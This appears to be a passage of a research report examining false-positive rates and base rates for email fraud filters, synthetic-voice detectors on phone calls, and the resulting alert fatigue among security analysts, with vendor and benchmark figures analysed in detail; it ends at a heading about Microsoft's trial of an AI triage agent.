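If one message in 50,000 is an attack, Proofpoint misses about 1% of attacks, a thousand times the 0.001% that its detection rate implies. The two claims agree only if about 2% of messages are threats. That is possible, because Proofpoint's gateway screens mail before Microsoft or Google removes anything, and most of what it blocks is probably mass phishing and malware.

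A high overall recall can hide poor results on a rare type of fraud. If 2% of messages are threats and one in 50,000 is a business email compromise (BEC) attack, BEC makes up one threat in 1,000. A filter could miss every BEC email and still block 99.9% of threats.

Proofpoint's false positive rate would be about a tenth of BEC-Guard's corrected rate. The company says customers can see its error rates on their dashboards, but it does not explain how it learns that an email was wrongly blocked.

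### Microsoft and Proofpoint judge each other

Since July 2025, Microsoft has compared its own filter, Defender, with other companies' gateways, which screen mail before it reaches Defender, and add-ons, which screen it afterwards. For the gateway comparison, it counts the high-severity threats missed per 1,000 protected users. Microsoft found that Defender missed 59% fewer of these than the best competing gateway between February and April 2026.

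A rate per user does not measure recall, because companies that buy a separate gateway may receive more attacks than those that don't. Microsoft also supplies the data and decides what counts as a threat, so an attack that its own systems never recognised would probably not count as a miss for any filter.

Add-ons increased the number of malicious emails caught by an average of 0.13% in the same three months, down from 0.24% in the previous report. According to the method Microsoft described in 2025, this is a percentage of everything Defender caught, so the add-ons found 13 more malicious emails for every 10,000 that Defender caught. Those 13 could be a large share of what Defender missed. If Defender had let only 20 through, the add-ons would have caught 65% of them. Calculating the real share requires knowing how many malicious emails both products missed.

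Microsoft also reports that Defender accounted for 96% of the malicious emails that any product removed after delivery, up from 70.8% a quarter earlier. This percentage also excludes malicious emails that stayed in the inbox.

Microsoft has also changed how it counts caught and missed threats. In *Clarity in complexity*, the second report in the series, it corrected a method that could credit an add-on with threats that Defender had ultimately blocked. At that time, it still did not count a threat as missed if a gateway removed it shortly after delivery. By the third report, *From transparency to action*, it counted only detection before delivery. Figures from different quarters are therefore not fully comparable.

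None of the four reports gives a false positive rate for Defender or its competitors. The first has a category for "non-malicious" emails that add-ons moved out of the inbox, but that category combines false positives with messages customers preferred to have moved. SE Labs, a company that tests security products, reviewed the method for Microsoft. The review makes the comparison more credible but doesn't supply the missing rates.

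Proofpoint's comparison with Microsoft favours its own product. In trials at 696 organisations between July 2025 and April 2026, a median of 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. Proofpoint counted a median of 408 threats per 1,000 users a year that Microsoft's filter had delivered, about 5% of them BEC. That is about 22 BEC emails per 1,000 users a year, which is at least plausible because it is close to the limit of 25 implied by Barracuda's older data.

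The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft divides the add-ons' extra catches by everything Defender caught, while Proofpoint considers only threats it blocked itself. Each treats its own verdicts as correct. If Proofpoint wrongly blocks a legitimate email that Microsoft delivers, its method could count that as a miss by Microsoft. It also leaves out threats that both companies let through. Proofpoint advises readers to run a trial on their own mail rather than believe vendors' comparisons, including its own.

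### Independent tests use few honest emails

Virus Bulletin, a British organisation that tests security software, measures false positives. Its *VB ESA* (2026) reports on a May 2026 test of two add-ons for Microsoft 365, Coro and Elpha Secure. Microsoft's basic filter blocked all 3,704 phishing emails, so there were none left to test the add-ons on. It also blocked five of the 376 legitimate emails, and both add-ons let the other 371 through.

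By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 371 emails shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.8%, so there could still be nearly 8,000 false alarms per million emails. The test contained no newsletters, which are among the honest emails most likely to resemble spam. Virus Bulletin's certification also permits one false alarm, which in a sample this size is a rate of about 2,700 per million.

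A perfect score on 371 legitimate emails is weak evidence that a filter rarely raises false alarms. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), which tests complete filters, Coro wrongly flagged 0.38% of legitimate emails. A filter with that false positive rate would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 371.

Microsoft's five errors amount to 1.3% of the legitimate emails, but the sample is too small for a reliable rate. Virus Bulletin used a basic licence without Defender and warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft's filter from the test.

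In August 2026, Virus Bulletin repeated the test with 9,725 phishing emails. Microsoft's filter let four of them through, and the add-ons again raised no false alarms. The malicious mail in both tests came largely from services that collect spam. These collections contain mostly mass mailings and are unlikely to include many emails written for a single recipient, like the one to Joe Barnes.

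## How reliable are synthetic-voice detectors on real calls?

The best synthetic-voice detectors make very few mistakes on clean recordings, but phone calls are harder, and few results from live calls have been published. In a realistic test at Microsoft, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech missed 12% to 24% of synthetic voices. If one call in 10,000 used a synthetic voice, a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine callers would raise about ten false alarms for each synthetic voice it caught.

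### From a few seconds of sound to a score

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors built at Microsoft with telephone banking in mind. Each detector receives a call as 8,000 numbers per second of sound, removes the silences, and converts the remaining speech into features. In the simplest version, the features are the strength of the sound in each of 64 frequency bands from moment to moment. The larger versions get their features from WavLM, a general speech model with about 317 million parameters.

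A neural network trained on labelled recordings then reduces the features to two numbers, one for "synthetic" and one for "genuine". The score is half the difference between them, so a higher score means the voice is more likely to be synthetic.

Developers often can't tell which patterns such a network has learned, but some detectors look for specific ones. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how the voice's energy is spread across high and low frequencies, because speech generators tend to get the high ones wrong. It also checks for the faint noise that a real microphone adds to a recording, which synthetic speech lacks. These traces come from how the sound was made and have nothing to do with what the caller wants, so the score changes whenever something between the speaker and the detector removes them or adds similar ones.

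### What moves the score

A traditional phone line removes some of the traces that detectors use to identify synthetic speech. It carries 8,000 samples per second, so it can't transmit sound above 4 kilohertz, and the traces that SENTRY relies on most lie between 8 and 11 kilohertz. SENTRY's equal error rate, which is its error rate when set so that the false positive and miss rates are equal, was 1.25% on wideband audio and 5.05% on a simulated phone line. The two tests used different speakers and voice generators, so the phone line may not explain the whole difference.

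Phone networks also compress speech with codecs, programs that discard detail to save bandwidth, and this can make a detector mistake a genuine voice for a fake. The model in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) recognised nearly all the synthetic clips in one large test. Its errors came from genuine clips that had been compressed, some of them extremely. Training can create the same problem. Delgado and colleagues made extra training "fakes" by running genuine speech through codecs based on neural networks. This improved detection, but a detector trained this way might also flag an honest caller whose phone or meeting app used a similar codec.

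Room echo and background sounds can also make detectors less accurate. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) added simulated room echo to test recordings, and the equal error rates of three leading open-source detectors rose by half. In another study, background music lowered accuracy by about 18%, mainly because detectors missed more fakes.

A short clip gives the detector less audio to analyze. One commercial product, Reality Defender, does not accept clips shorter than 1.5 seconds, which would exclude many one-word answers.

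Unfamiliar voice generators can affect a detector's accuracy more than the phone line does. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), one detector's equal error rate ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% across codecs, but from 0.5% to 7.7% across attacks. Even a very good detector can do much worse on one generator than on others. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the security company Neural Defend tested its own detector on about 788,000 synthetic clips from 31 generators. The detector missed only 665, but 635 of those came from a single generator, BigVGAN. It missed 5% of BigVGAN's clips, about 60 times its average miss rate.

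### Why the equal error rate is the wrong figure for call screening

A detector with an equal error rate of 4% wrongly flags 40,000 of every million genuine callers at the threshold where it also misses 4% of synthetic voices. That is too many false alarms for a call centre, so it would choose a stricter threshold and miss more synthetic voices. The equal error rate doesn't show how many more, because two detectors with the same rate can differ greatly in how many synthetic voices they score above nearly all genuine ones.

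Delgado and colleagues therefore also report the share of synthetic voices a detector misses when its threshold allows 1% false positives. The table gives both figures for one of their detectors on four public test sets.

| Test set | Equal error rate | Synthetic voices missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (deepfake track) | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.8% | 33.8% |
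| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.1% | 10.5% |

The detector had a lower equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 than on ASVspoof 2019, but it missed three times as many synthetic voices at 1% false positives. Adding speech processed by neural codecs to the training data lowered the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 from 4.4% to 3.8%, but raised misses at 1% false positives from 28.4% to 33.8%.

A call centre that wanted only 100 false alarms per million genuine calls would need a much stricter threshold again, with more misses.

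The organisers of ASVspoof 5, the latest in a series of public competitions for voice detectors, stopped using the equal error rate as their main measure. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, replaced it with a cost:

cost = miss rate + β × false positive rate

The weight β depends on the base rate and on how much worse a missed fake is than a false alarm. The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that a missed fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. If only one clip in 10,000 were fake, the same ratio would give a β of about 1,000. A detector could therefore win the competition with a false positive rate that would be far too high when fakes are that rare.

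The competition also showed that a threshold set in advance can fail. The winning entry had an equal error rate of 2.59%, but it would have accepted every fake as genuine at the threshold implied by the organisers' assumptions, because the team had not calibrated its scores as likelihood ratios. Calibration was optional, and a company can choose its own threshold from recorded calls. To do so, it needs a large set of calls that it knows to be genuine, and it has to recheck the threshold after each detector update.

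### What the benchmarks tested

ASVspoof 5 has the most demanding design of the laboratory tests. Its main test contains 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fake ones made with 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. The people who made the fakes could first test them against detectors and improve them. The genuine speech comes from volunteers with ordinary recording equipment, and most clips of both kinds have gone through one of 11 kinds of compression or transmission. An international group of researchers runs ASVspoof 5 with partial support from public agencies in Japan, France and Finland. Pindrop, which sells voice detectors, sponsored the accompanying workshop.

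Two older detectors that had done well in earlier competitions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the official training data reached 8.6%, and the winner, which also used outside data, reached 2.59%. Detectors have improved a lot since. Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for ARCAS, with 219 false alarms among the genuine clips, a false positive rate of 0.16%. The company ran this test itself, on data that anyone can download. Results on such data can overstate a detector's accuracy, because *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* found that training on speech from the same source as the test data halved the equal error rate.

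The Speech Deepfake Arena tests each detector on 14 public data sets that cover many kinds of recording. Universities and research institutes run it with Validsoft, a British company that sells voice security. In 2025 the open-source detector AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019, the data set it was trained for, and 43% on internet clips of public figures.

The Arena also calculates a pooled rate, using one threshold for all 14 sets. This is closer to how a call centre would use a detector if it can't choose a new threshold for each caller. Whispeak's commercial detector had a pooled rate of 3.0%, about the same as its average over the separate sets. A detector from another company, Syntra, averaged 5.8% but had a pooled rate of 11.3%, so no single threshold suited every kind of recording. The best open-source detector had a pooled rate of 15.7%.

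Dowerah and colleagues' test sets are mostly laboratory collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used recordings that people had actually come across. Its 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit whose free service let journalists and others submit suspicious media. Three open-source detectors had an AUC of 0.99 or more on their original test data but only 0.43 to 0.58 on these recordings, an average fall of 48%. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

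The best of eight commercial audio models classified 89% of clips correctly, with 84% recall and 89% precision. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine clips. Users submitted clips that they found hard to judge, so ordinary phone calls might produce fewer false alarms. But when the researchers couldn't trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed with the audible signs, which favours the commercial models. The results date from December 2024, and the vendors have since released new versions.

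The most useful comparison of current commercial products is the *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, published in May 2026 by Podonos, a start-up that tests voice AI for other companies. Resemble AI, which sells one of the detectors in the comparison, has used Podonos to evaluate a voice generator. The benchmark covers eight detectors and 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret. The four open-source models were right about 48% to 63% of the time, and one of them labelled every clip as fake.

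The comparison had grown to 28 systems by the end of October, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026).

| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS (October) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Aurigin AI (May) | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Aurigin AI (October) | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 2.5% | 1.4% |
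| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Aurigin's overall accuracy rose between May and October, but so did its false positive rate. For a call centre with few synthetic callers, the May version would be better. ARCAS made only three mistakes in the test. Two or three of them were false alarms among 2,262 genuine clips, so its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.3%.

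The genuine clips are also easier to classify than real calls. They come from three public collections of people reading aloud, and vendors may have trained on some of the same recordings. Podonos has processed all the clips to imitate phone lines, but by November 2026 it had published no results for those versions.

Delgado and colleagues tested detectors on calls that were closer to real ones. They had 80 people in different countries phone contact-centre agents and act out honest and fraudulent calls, using their own phones and any voice generators they liked. Some played the synthetic voice through a loudspeaker next to the phone, and others fed it directly into the call. Detectors trained only on public data did far worse on these calls than on public tests. Adding training recordings that had passed through real phone calls helped more than switching to a larger model. With the full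 training data, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the directly fed voices and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, at a 1% false positive rate. The test contained only 1,143 genuine segments, too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

### A million calls

Suppose a contact centre receives a million calls, 100 of which use a synthetic voice. With Aurigin's error rates from May, the detector would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 1.5% of the other 999,900 calls, or about 15,000. Only 95 of the roughly 15,100 alarms would be correct, a precision of 0.6%.

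The figure of 100 is an assumption. The best available base rate comes from KT, a South Korean phone operator, and covers all voice phishing, not just synthetic voices. According to Financial News, KT analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and estimated that its alerts had prevented losses of 71 billion won. An earlier KT estimate assumed 41 million won per case. If KT used the same method again, 71 billion won corresponds to about 1,700 cases, or one call in 8,400. If 5% of those cases involved a cloned voice, which was KnowBe4's figure for attacks over Microsoft Teams, about six calls in a million would be voice-clone fraud.

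| Detector and test | False alarms per million calls | Precision with 100 synthetic calls | Precision with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurigin, Podonos, May | 15,000 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Aurigin, Podonos, October | 24,000 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Microsoft, voice fed into the call | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Microsoft, voice played through a loudspeaker | 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| ARCAS, Podonos, October | 1,000 | 9% | 0.6% |

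KT's figure covers calls to private phones and counts only the cases its system caught, so a bank's own line could have a very different rate. But the number of false alarms barely depends on the base rate. Even if 1,000 of the million callers used synthetic voices, Aurigin's detector from May would have a precision of only 6%.

### Phone operators' scam alerts

Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection* describes KT's original system, which converted the call to text and used a small language model to find statements typical of financial fraud. It did not check whether the voice was synthetic. A script detector like this can catch a human criminal whom a synthetic-voice detector would not flag, but it can miss a clone of a relative's voice making an ordinary-sounding request. KT later added a synthetic-voice detector and a tool that compares the caller's voice with recordings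 of known criminals.

KT announced an accuracy of 90.3% for the first two months of its voice phishing detection service. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that the figure came from 1,528 flagged calls, so it seems to be what this report calls precision. KT confirmed only 392 of those calls, or 26%, as coming from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as police or prosecutors. The real precision is probably between 26% and 90%. The known false alarms included honest calls about bills and debts, which use much of the same vocabulary as fraud. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* points out that KT did not reveal how often it flagged legitimate calls.

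The later figures allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. For the first half of 2025, KT reported an accuracy of 91.6% on the 14.6 million calls. This can't be the share of all calls classified correctly, because the system would then have been wrong about 1.2 million of them. If it is again the precision, and the 1,700 cases were again 26% of all alarms, there were roughly 6,700 alarms, of which some 560 were false, or one per 26,000 calls. If every unconfirmed alarm was false, the rate was one per 2,900 calls. Either rate would be much lower than the false positive rates of most voice detectors in the Podonos test. The estimate rests on several guesses about KT's methods, but KT could replace it with an actual figure by publishing its count of alarms.

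LG Uplus, a competitor, has published figures specifically for synthetic voices. *LG Uplus*, a case study by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, credits the company's "Anti Deepvoice" feature with detecting over 5,500 manipulated voice calls within a month of its launch. It puts the losses prevented at 290 billion won, or about 53 million won per call, as if nearly every flagged call would have led to a large theft. All voice phishing in South Korea cost victims 642 billion won in the first half of 2025, or 107 billion a month. It is hard to believe that one feature on one operator's phones prevented nearly three times that amount in a month.

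Many of the 5,500 calls were probably harmless. The same case study reports that the company's call assistant had flagged an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month since November 2024. If that average held in the month of the 5,500 detections, the assistant did not flag most of the calls with a supposedly synthetic voice as suspicious. A second GSMA case study, *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025), reports a detection accuracy of 95% for the system but no false positive rate.

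A false alarm has fairly mild consequences if it only puts a warning on the user's own screen, but operators have begun to pass alerts to others. SK Telecom can notify the user's family. KT announced that it would send alerts to K-Bank so that the bank could suspend withdrawals while a customer was still on the phone.

A contact centre could also combine the two kinds of detector. If a script detector flagged 80% of the 95 true alarms in the Aurigin example and 1% of the 15,000 false ones, 76 true alarms and 150 false ones would remain, a precision of 34%. The gain would be smaller at a bank, because honest callers also routinely ask about transfers and passwords.

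### Honest callers who get flagged

Detectors raise false alarms more often for some callers than for others. *DeepFense*, a comparison of many detector designs, found that some of the most accurate ones were severely biased by audio quality, language and the speaker's gender. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, three detectors flagged many genuine recordings from the Brazilian parliament as fake. A bank that tests a detector only on clear English speech could therefore underestimate how often it will flag customers with cheap phones or another first language. For this reason, *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing against several different collections of genuine speech.

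If a customer phones the bank once a month and the detector has a false positive rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 17%, assuming independent errors. In practice the errors would not be independent. A few customers, whose phones or voices the detector tends to misclassify, would trigger false alarms on call after call, while most would never trigger one.

Some honest callers use synthetic voices, either by typing into a speech aid or by having an AI assistant phone a company on their behalf. A detector that flags these calls is right about the voice, but the flag is a false alarm for fraud. More accurate voice detection would not prevent these false alarms. If one caller in 1,000 used a speech aid or an AI assistant, a perfect detector would flag 1,000 of these calls per million along with the 100 criminals, so 9% of its alarms would be fraud. If AI assistants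 made one call in 100, the share would fall to 1%.

The hardest case is a person who recorded their voice before losing it to illness and now speaks through a clone of it. When they phone their bank, they sound the same as a fraudster using a clone of their voice. Audio analysis cannot distinguish the two, so the bank needs other information about the caller.

Screening also burdens some people while mainly benefiting others. If each flagged caller had to answer two minutes of extra questions, the 15,000 genuine callers in the Aurigin example would lose 500 hours in total. Most of the benefit goes to the bank and the would-be victims of the 95 attacks. People who depend on speech aids would be burdened most, because they would face the questions on nearly every call and take longer to answer them.

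### Scoring a call more than once

Many published detectors judge a complete recording, but a bank needs an answer before the caller has moved any money. *Liveness Detection for Audio Deepfake and Voice Clone Detection*, a vendor's submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a system that scores a call in two-second chunks. The system can catch a voice that turns synthetic halfway through, which a single early score would miss.

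Each new score is also another chance for a false alarm. A five-minute call with continuous speech contains 150 chunks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to flag the call, 78% of genuine calls would be flagged. Reducing that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 15,000 per chunk. Real errors tend to repeat within a call, since the phone and the speaker stay the same, so a 1% rate per chunk would flag somewhere between 1% and 78% of genuine calls. Published rates for single clips therefore don't directly apply to calls that are scored repeatedly.

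SENTRY reduces the problem by smoothing its scores over time. Suppose the running score gives a weight of 20% to the newest chunk and 80% to its previous value, and the threshold is 0.5. If a genuine caller has a running score of 0.1 and one chunk scores 0.9, perhaps because of a cough, the running score rises only to 0.26 and doesn't trigger an alarm. A synthetic voice that scores 0.9 in every chunk passes the threshold at the fourth chunk, after eight seconds.

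Smoothing removes errors that come and go, but not those from a bad line or an unusual voice, which shift every chunk's score in the same direction. Smoothing also makes short fakes harder to catch. If a criminal uses a clone for only the three seconds it takes to confirm a payment, the running score may never reach the threshold.

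## What do people do when most alarms are false?

When most alarms are false, people leave some unopened, respond less readily to the rest, and may overlook real attacks in the emails they do read. This decline in attention and response is usually called alert fatigue. It has at least three causes, which call for different remedies: too little time to review the queue, less trust in alarms that are usually wrong, and the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. An AI agent can remove most of the queue, but in Microsoft's trial of such an agent, analysts who saw its verdicts were much more likely to miss an attack that it had wrongly cleared.

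### A thousand alarms a day

The filter in the million-email example raises about 1,000 alarms a day, 19 of them real. According to Microsoft, as reported in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), an analyst can take up to 30 minutes to confirm that a reported email is harmless. At that pace, the alarms would take about 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 analysts.

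Thirty minutes is an upper limit, and measured times are much shorter. In Microsoft's own trial, reported in Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), unaided analysts took about 2.3 minutes per email. The paper gives the times in seconds, but they must be minutes, because nobody could open and read a folder of files in two seconds. At that rate, a thousand alarms would take 38 hours, or about a working day for five analysts. The security staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who dismissed most alarms in two seconds, would need about 45 minutes. A plausible invoice from a real supplier would take longer to check, because it might require a phone call.

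A team without enough hours catches fewer attacks, however good its filter is:

share of attacks caught = filter's recall × share of alarms opened × analyst's recall

Suppose the team opens 100 of the 1,019 alarms at random and recognises 79% of the attacks it sees, as unaided analysts did in Microsoft's trial. It would catch about 7% of the attacks (0.95 × 0.098 × 0.79). Ranking the alarms, as the Berkeley detector does, and opening the most suspicious first would raise that share a great deal.

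In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and its security team had nine members. If all nine had spent an eight-hour day only on alerts, each alert would have received between 2 and 11 seconds of one person's time. In 2020 the centre began automatically blocking the addresses involved in some of the alerts. The same staff also had to investigate the real attacks, and each investigation took an average of 53 days.

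Working in a hurry might also make people worse at judging the emails they open, but the evidence for this is weaker. Zhuo and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people half an hour to manage 45 emails, four of them phishing. People with a high workload spent half as long reading, but workload had no overall effect on how often they clicked on the phishing emails. With so few people and phishing emails, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that people were less accurate when they had more emails to judge and half of them were phishing. Binghamton University reports a study in which multitasking sometimes made people much worse at detecting phishing, although short reminders helped.

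### What analysts mean by "false"

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers. The title comes from one analyst, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false and said staff still had to look at them. Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. The few who gave numbers differed widely. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200.

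An earlier study seems to contradict this. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the same line of work, who did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "false". Some analysts call an alarm false only if the tool reported something that did not happen. If the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the cause was innocent, they call the alarm a "benign trigger". For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called something like a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, and the analysts felt they could not switch the rule off.

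Email filters also have benign triggers, where the filter detects something real but harmless, such as a mismatch between Jane Smith's name and her private email address. These alarms still count as false positives when the aim is to find fraud.

Yang and colleagues' data show how much the definition matters. Of the 14.4 million alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers, such as the centre's own security scans, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The researchers could not explain the other 24%. Precision depends on which of these alerts count as true:

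| What counts as a true alarm | Precision |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks only (2018–2022) | 0.01% |
| Successful and failed attacks (2020–2022) | At least 27% |
| Anything that correctly matched a rule (2020–2022) | At least 76% |

The first and last figures describe the same monitor, though a vendor could quote only the last and an analyst only the first. Better recognition of attacks would not remove most benign triggers, because the team first has to know what its own organisation is doing. For example, the most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that someone on the security team had set up as a test and not documented.

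Teams sometimes catch an attack despite a long queue of alerts. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant, and the team still caught it. The team had written a rule specifically for mining after an earlier incident of the same kind. But four of the 11 successful attacks from this period raised no relevant alert.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well twelve analysts at a European company could tell true alarms from false ones, using six cases from their own workplace. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. At least four of the cases were harmless, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have been right at least two thirds of the time. An analyst who dismisses a false alarm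 for the wrong reason may later dismiss a similar one that is real.

### Less trust in alarms that are usually wrong

Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises psychologists' tests of this idea with other kinds of alarm. When experimenters told people that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people responded to roughly that share of its alarms. When people could check an alarm, they checked more often and took longer to respond if they knew the system was unreliable. When they could not check, they tended to respond to every alarm or to none.

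Responding to alarms only as often as they are real works badly when very few are real. An analyst who did this with the filter in the million-email example, and could not tell which alarms were more likely to be real, would follow up 19 of the 1,019 alarms each day and find a real attack about once every three days. The alarms in these experiments were real at least 25% of the time, so nobody knows whether people would behave this way at 1.9%.

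Layman and Roden asked 52 people recruited at a university to act as junior security analysts and decide which alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. In each case, someone had logged in to the same account from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in too short a time to travel between them. Some alarms had innocent causes, such as software that makes a user appear to be in another country. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the alarms were.

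| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms passed on (calculated from means) | 28% | 23% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden suggest behavioural reasons for the fall in precision, such as having seen too few real alarms to learn to recognise them. But most of the fall is arithmetic. The group with mostly false alarms passed on a slightly smaller share of its false alarms than the other group did, but it had 43 of them to judge instead of 25, and only 7 true alarms. Its longer working time is better evidence that the queue changed people's behaviour. It spent an average of four minutes for each true alarm it found, compared with about 43 seconds in the other group.

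The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but with only seven true alarms per person, a real decline could easily have gone undetected. Participants did not ignore the alarms. One reported passing on many more than seemed necessary so that no threat would go unnoticed. Similarly, an engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts who monitor other companies' networks are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. People who can pass an alarm to someone else with little consequence for themselves may therefore respond to a bad detector by reporting too much. The last person to receive the alarm cannot pass it on, and a one-hour experiment cannot show how that person behaves after six months.

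The 2013 attack on the American retailer Target is a well-known case of a neglected alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that newly installed software detected malware designed to steal customers' card data, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Distrust from earlier false alarms may explain both decisions, but this is a guess.

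### Missing attacks because they are rare

The low-prevalence effect can occur even when people have plenty of time and no reason to distrust an alarm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a typical laboratory result, in which 141 people looked for targets in images. They found 58% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%, so people seem to have raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before reporting a target. That is sensible if both kinds of error are equally bad, because a doubtful item is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare, but it is a poor strategy if a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

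The effect also appears in more specialised work. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, trainees and novices missed 29% of targets when half of the comparisons contained one, and 13% when more than half did.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested for the effect in email. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the base rate lowered it by about the same amount.

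The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, as Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) notes. At a base rate of 1%, each person saw only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the main result depends on about 33 attacks in total.

Later results are mixed. For a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and base rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in their miss rates, thresholds or ability to tell phishing from legitimate mail. Sarno and Neider found in one experiment that rarer phishing made people worse at telling the two apart, but their participants detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, which left little room for a decline. The low-prevalence effect is well established for visual search and probably occurs with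 email too, but these studies do not show how large it is for email.

None of the email experiments tested an attack rate below 1%, which is 500 times the rate of one attack in 50,000 emails. For an analyst, the relevant base rate is the filter's precision, because the analyst sees only flagged emails. That precision is 1.9%, which is within the range Sawyer and Hancock tested. The base rate is far lower for other employees. If the filter lets through one attack per million emails, someone who receives 100 emails a day will see one about every 10,000 days. The better the filter, the less likely people are to notice the attacks that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox."

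People also seem to judge emails differently in tests than at work. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants missed 25.3% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones. Hardly anyone at work reports 11 of every 100 legitimate emails they receive, so employees must have a much higher threshold for reporting, and they probably miss more than a quarter of attacks.

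More practice with phishing might counteract the effect. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues found in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (2023) that people who saw phishing more often during training became better at recognising it. Layman and Roden cite a similar result for network alarms, in which people trained on a queue where 52% of the alarms were real threats later did better than people trained on one where 12% were. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing. But to raise the base rate to 1% for someone who gets 100 emails a day, a company would have to send that person a fake attack every day. Planting test attacks in the analysts' queue would be more practical because analysts examine far fewer emails.

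### Microsoft's trial of an AI agent

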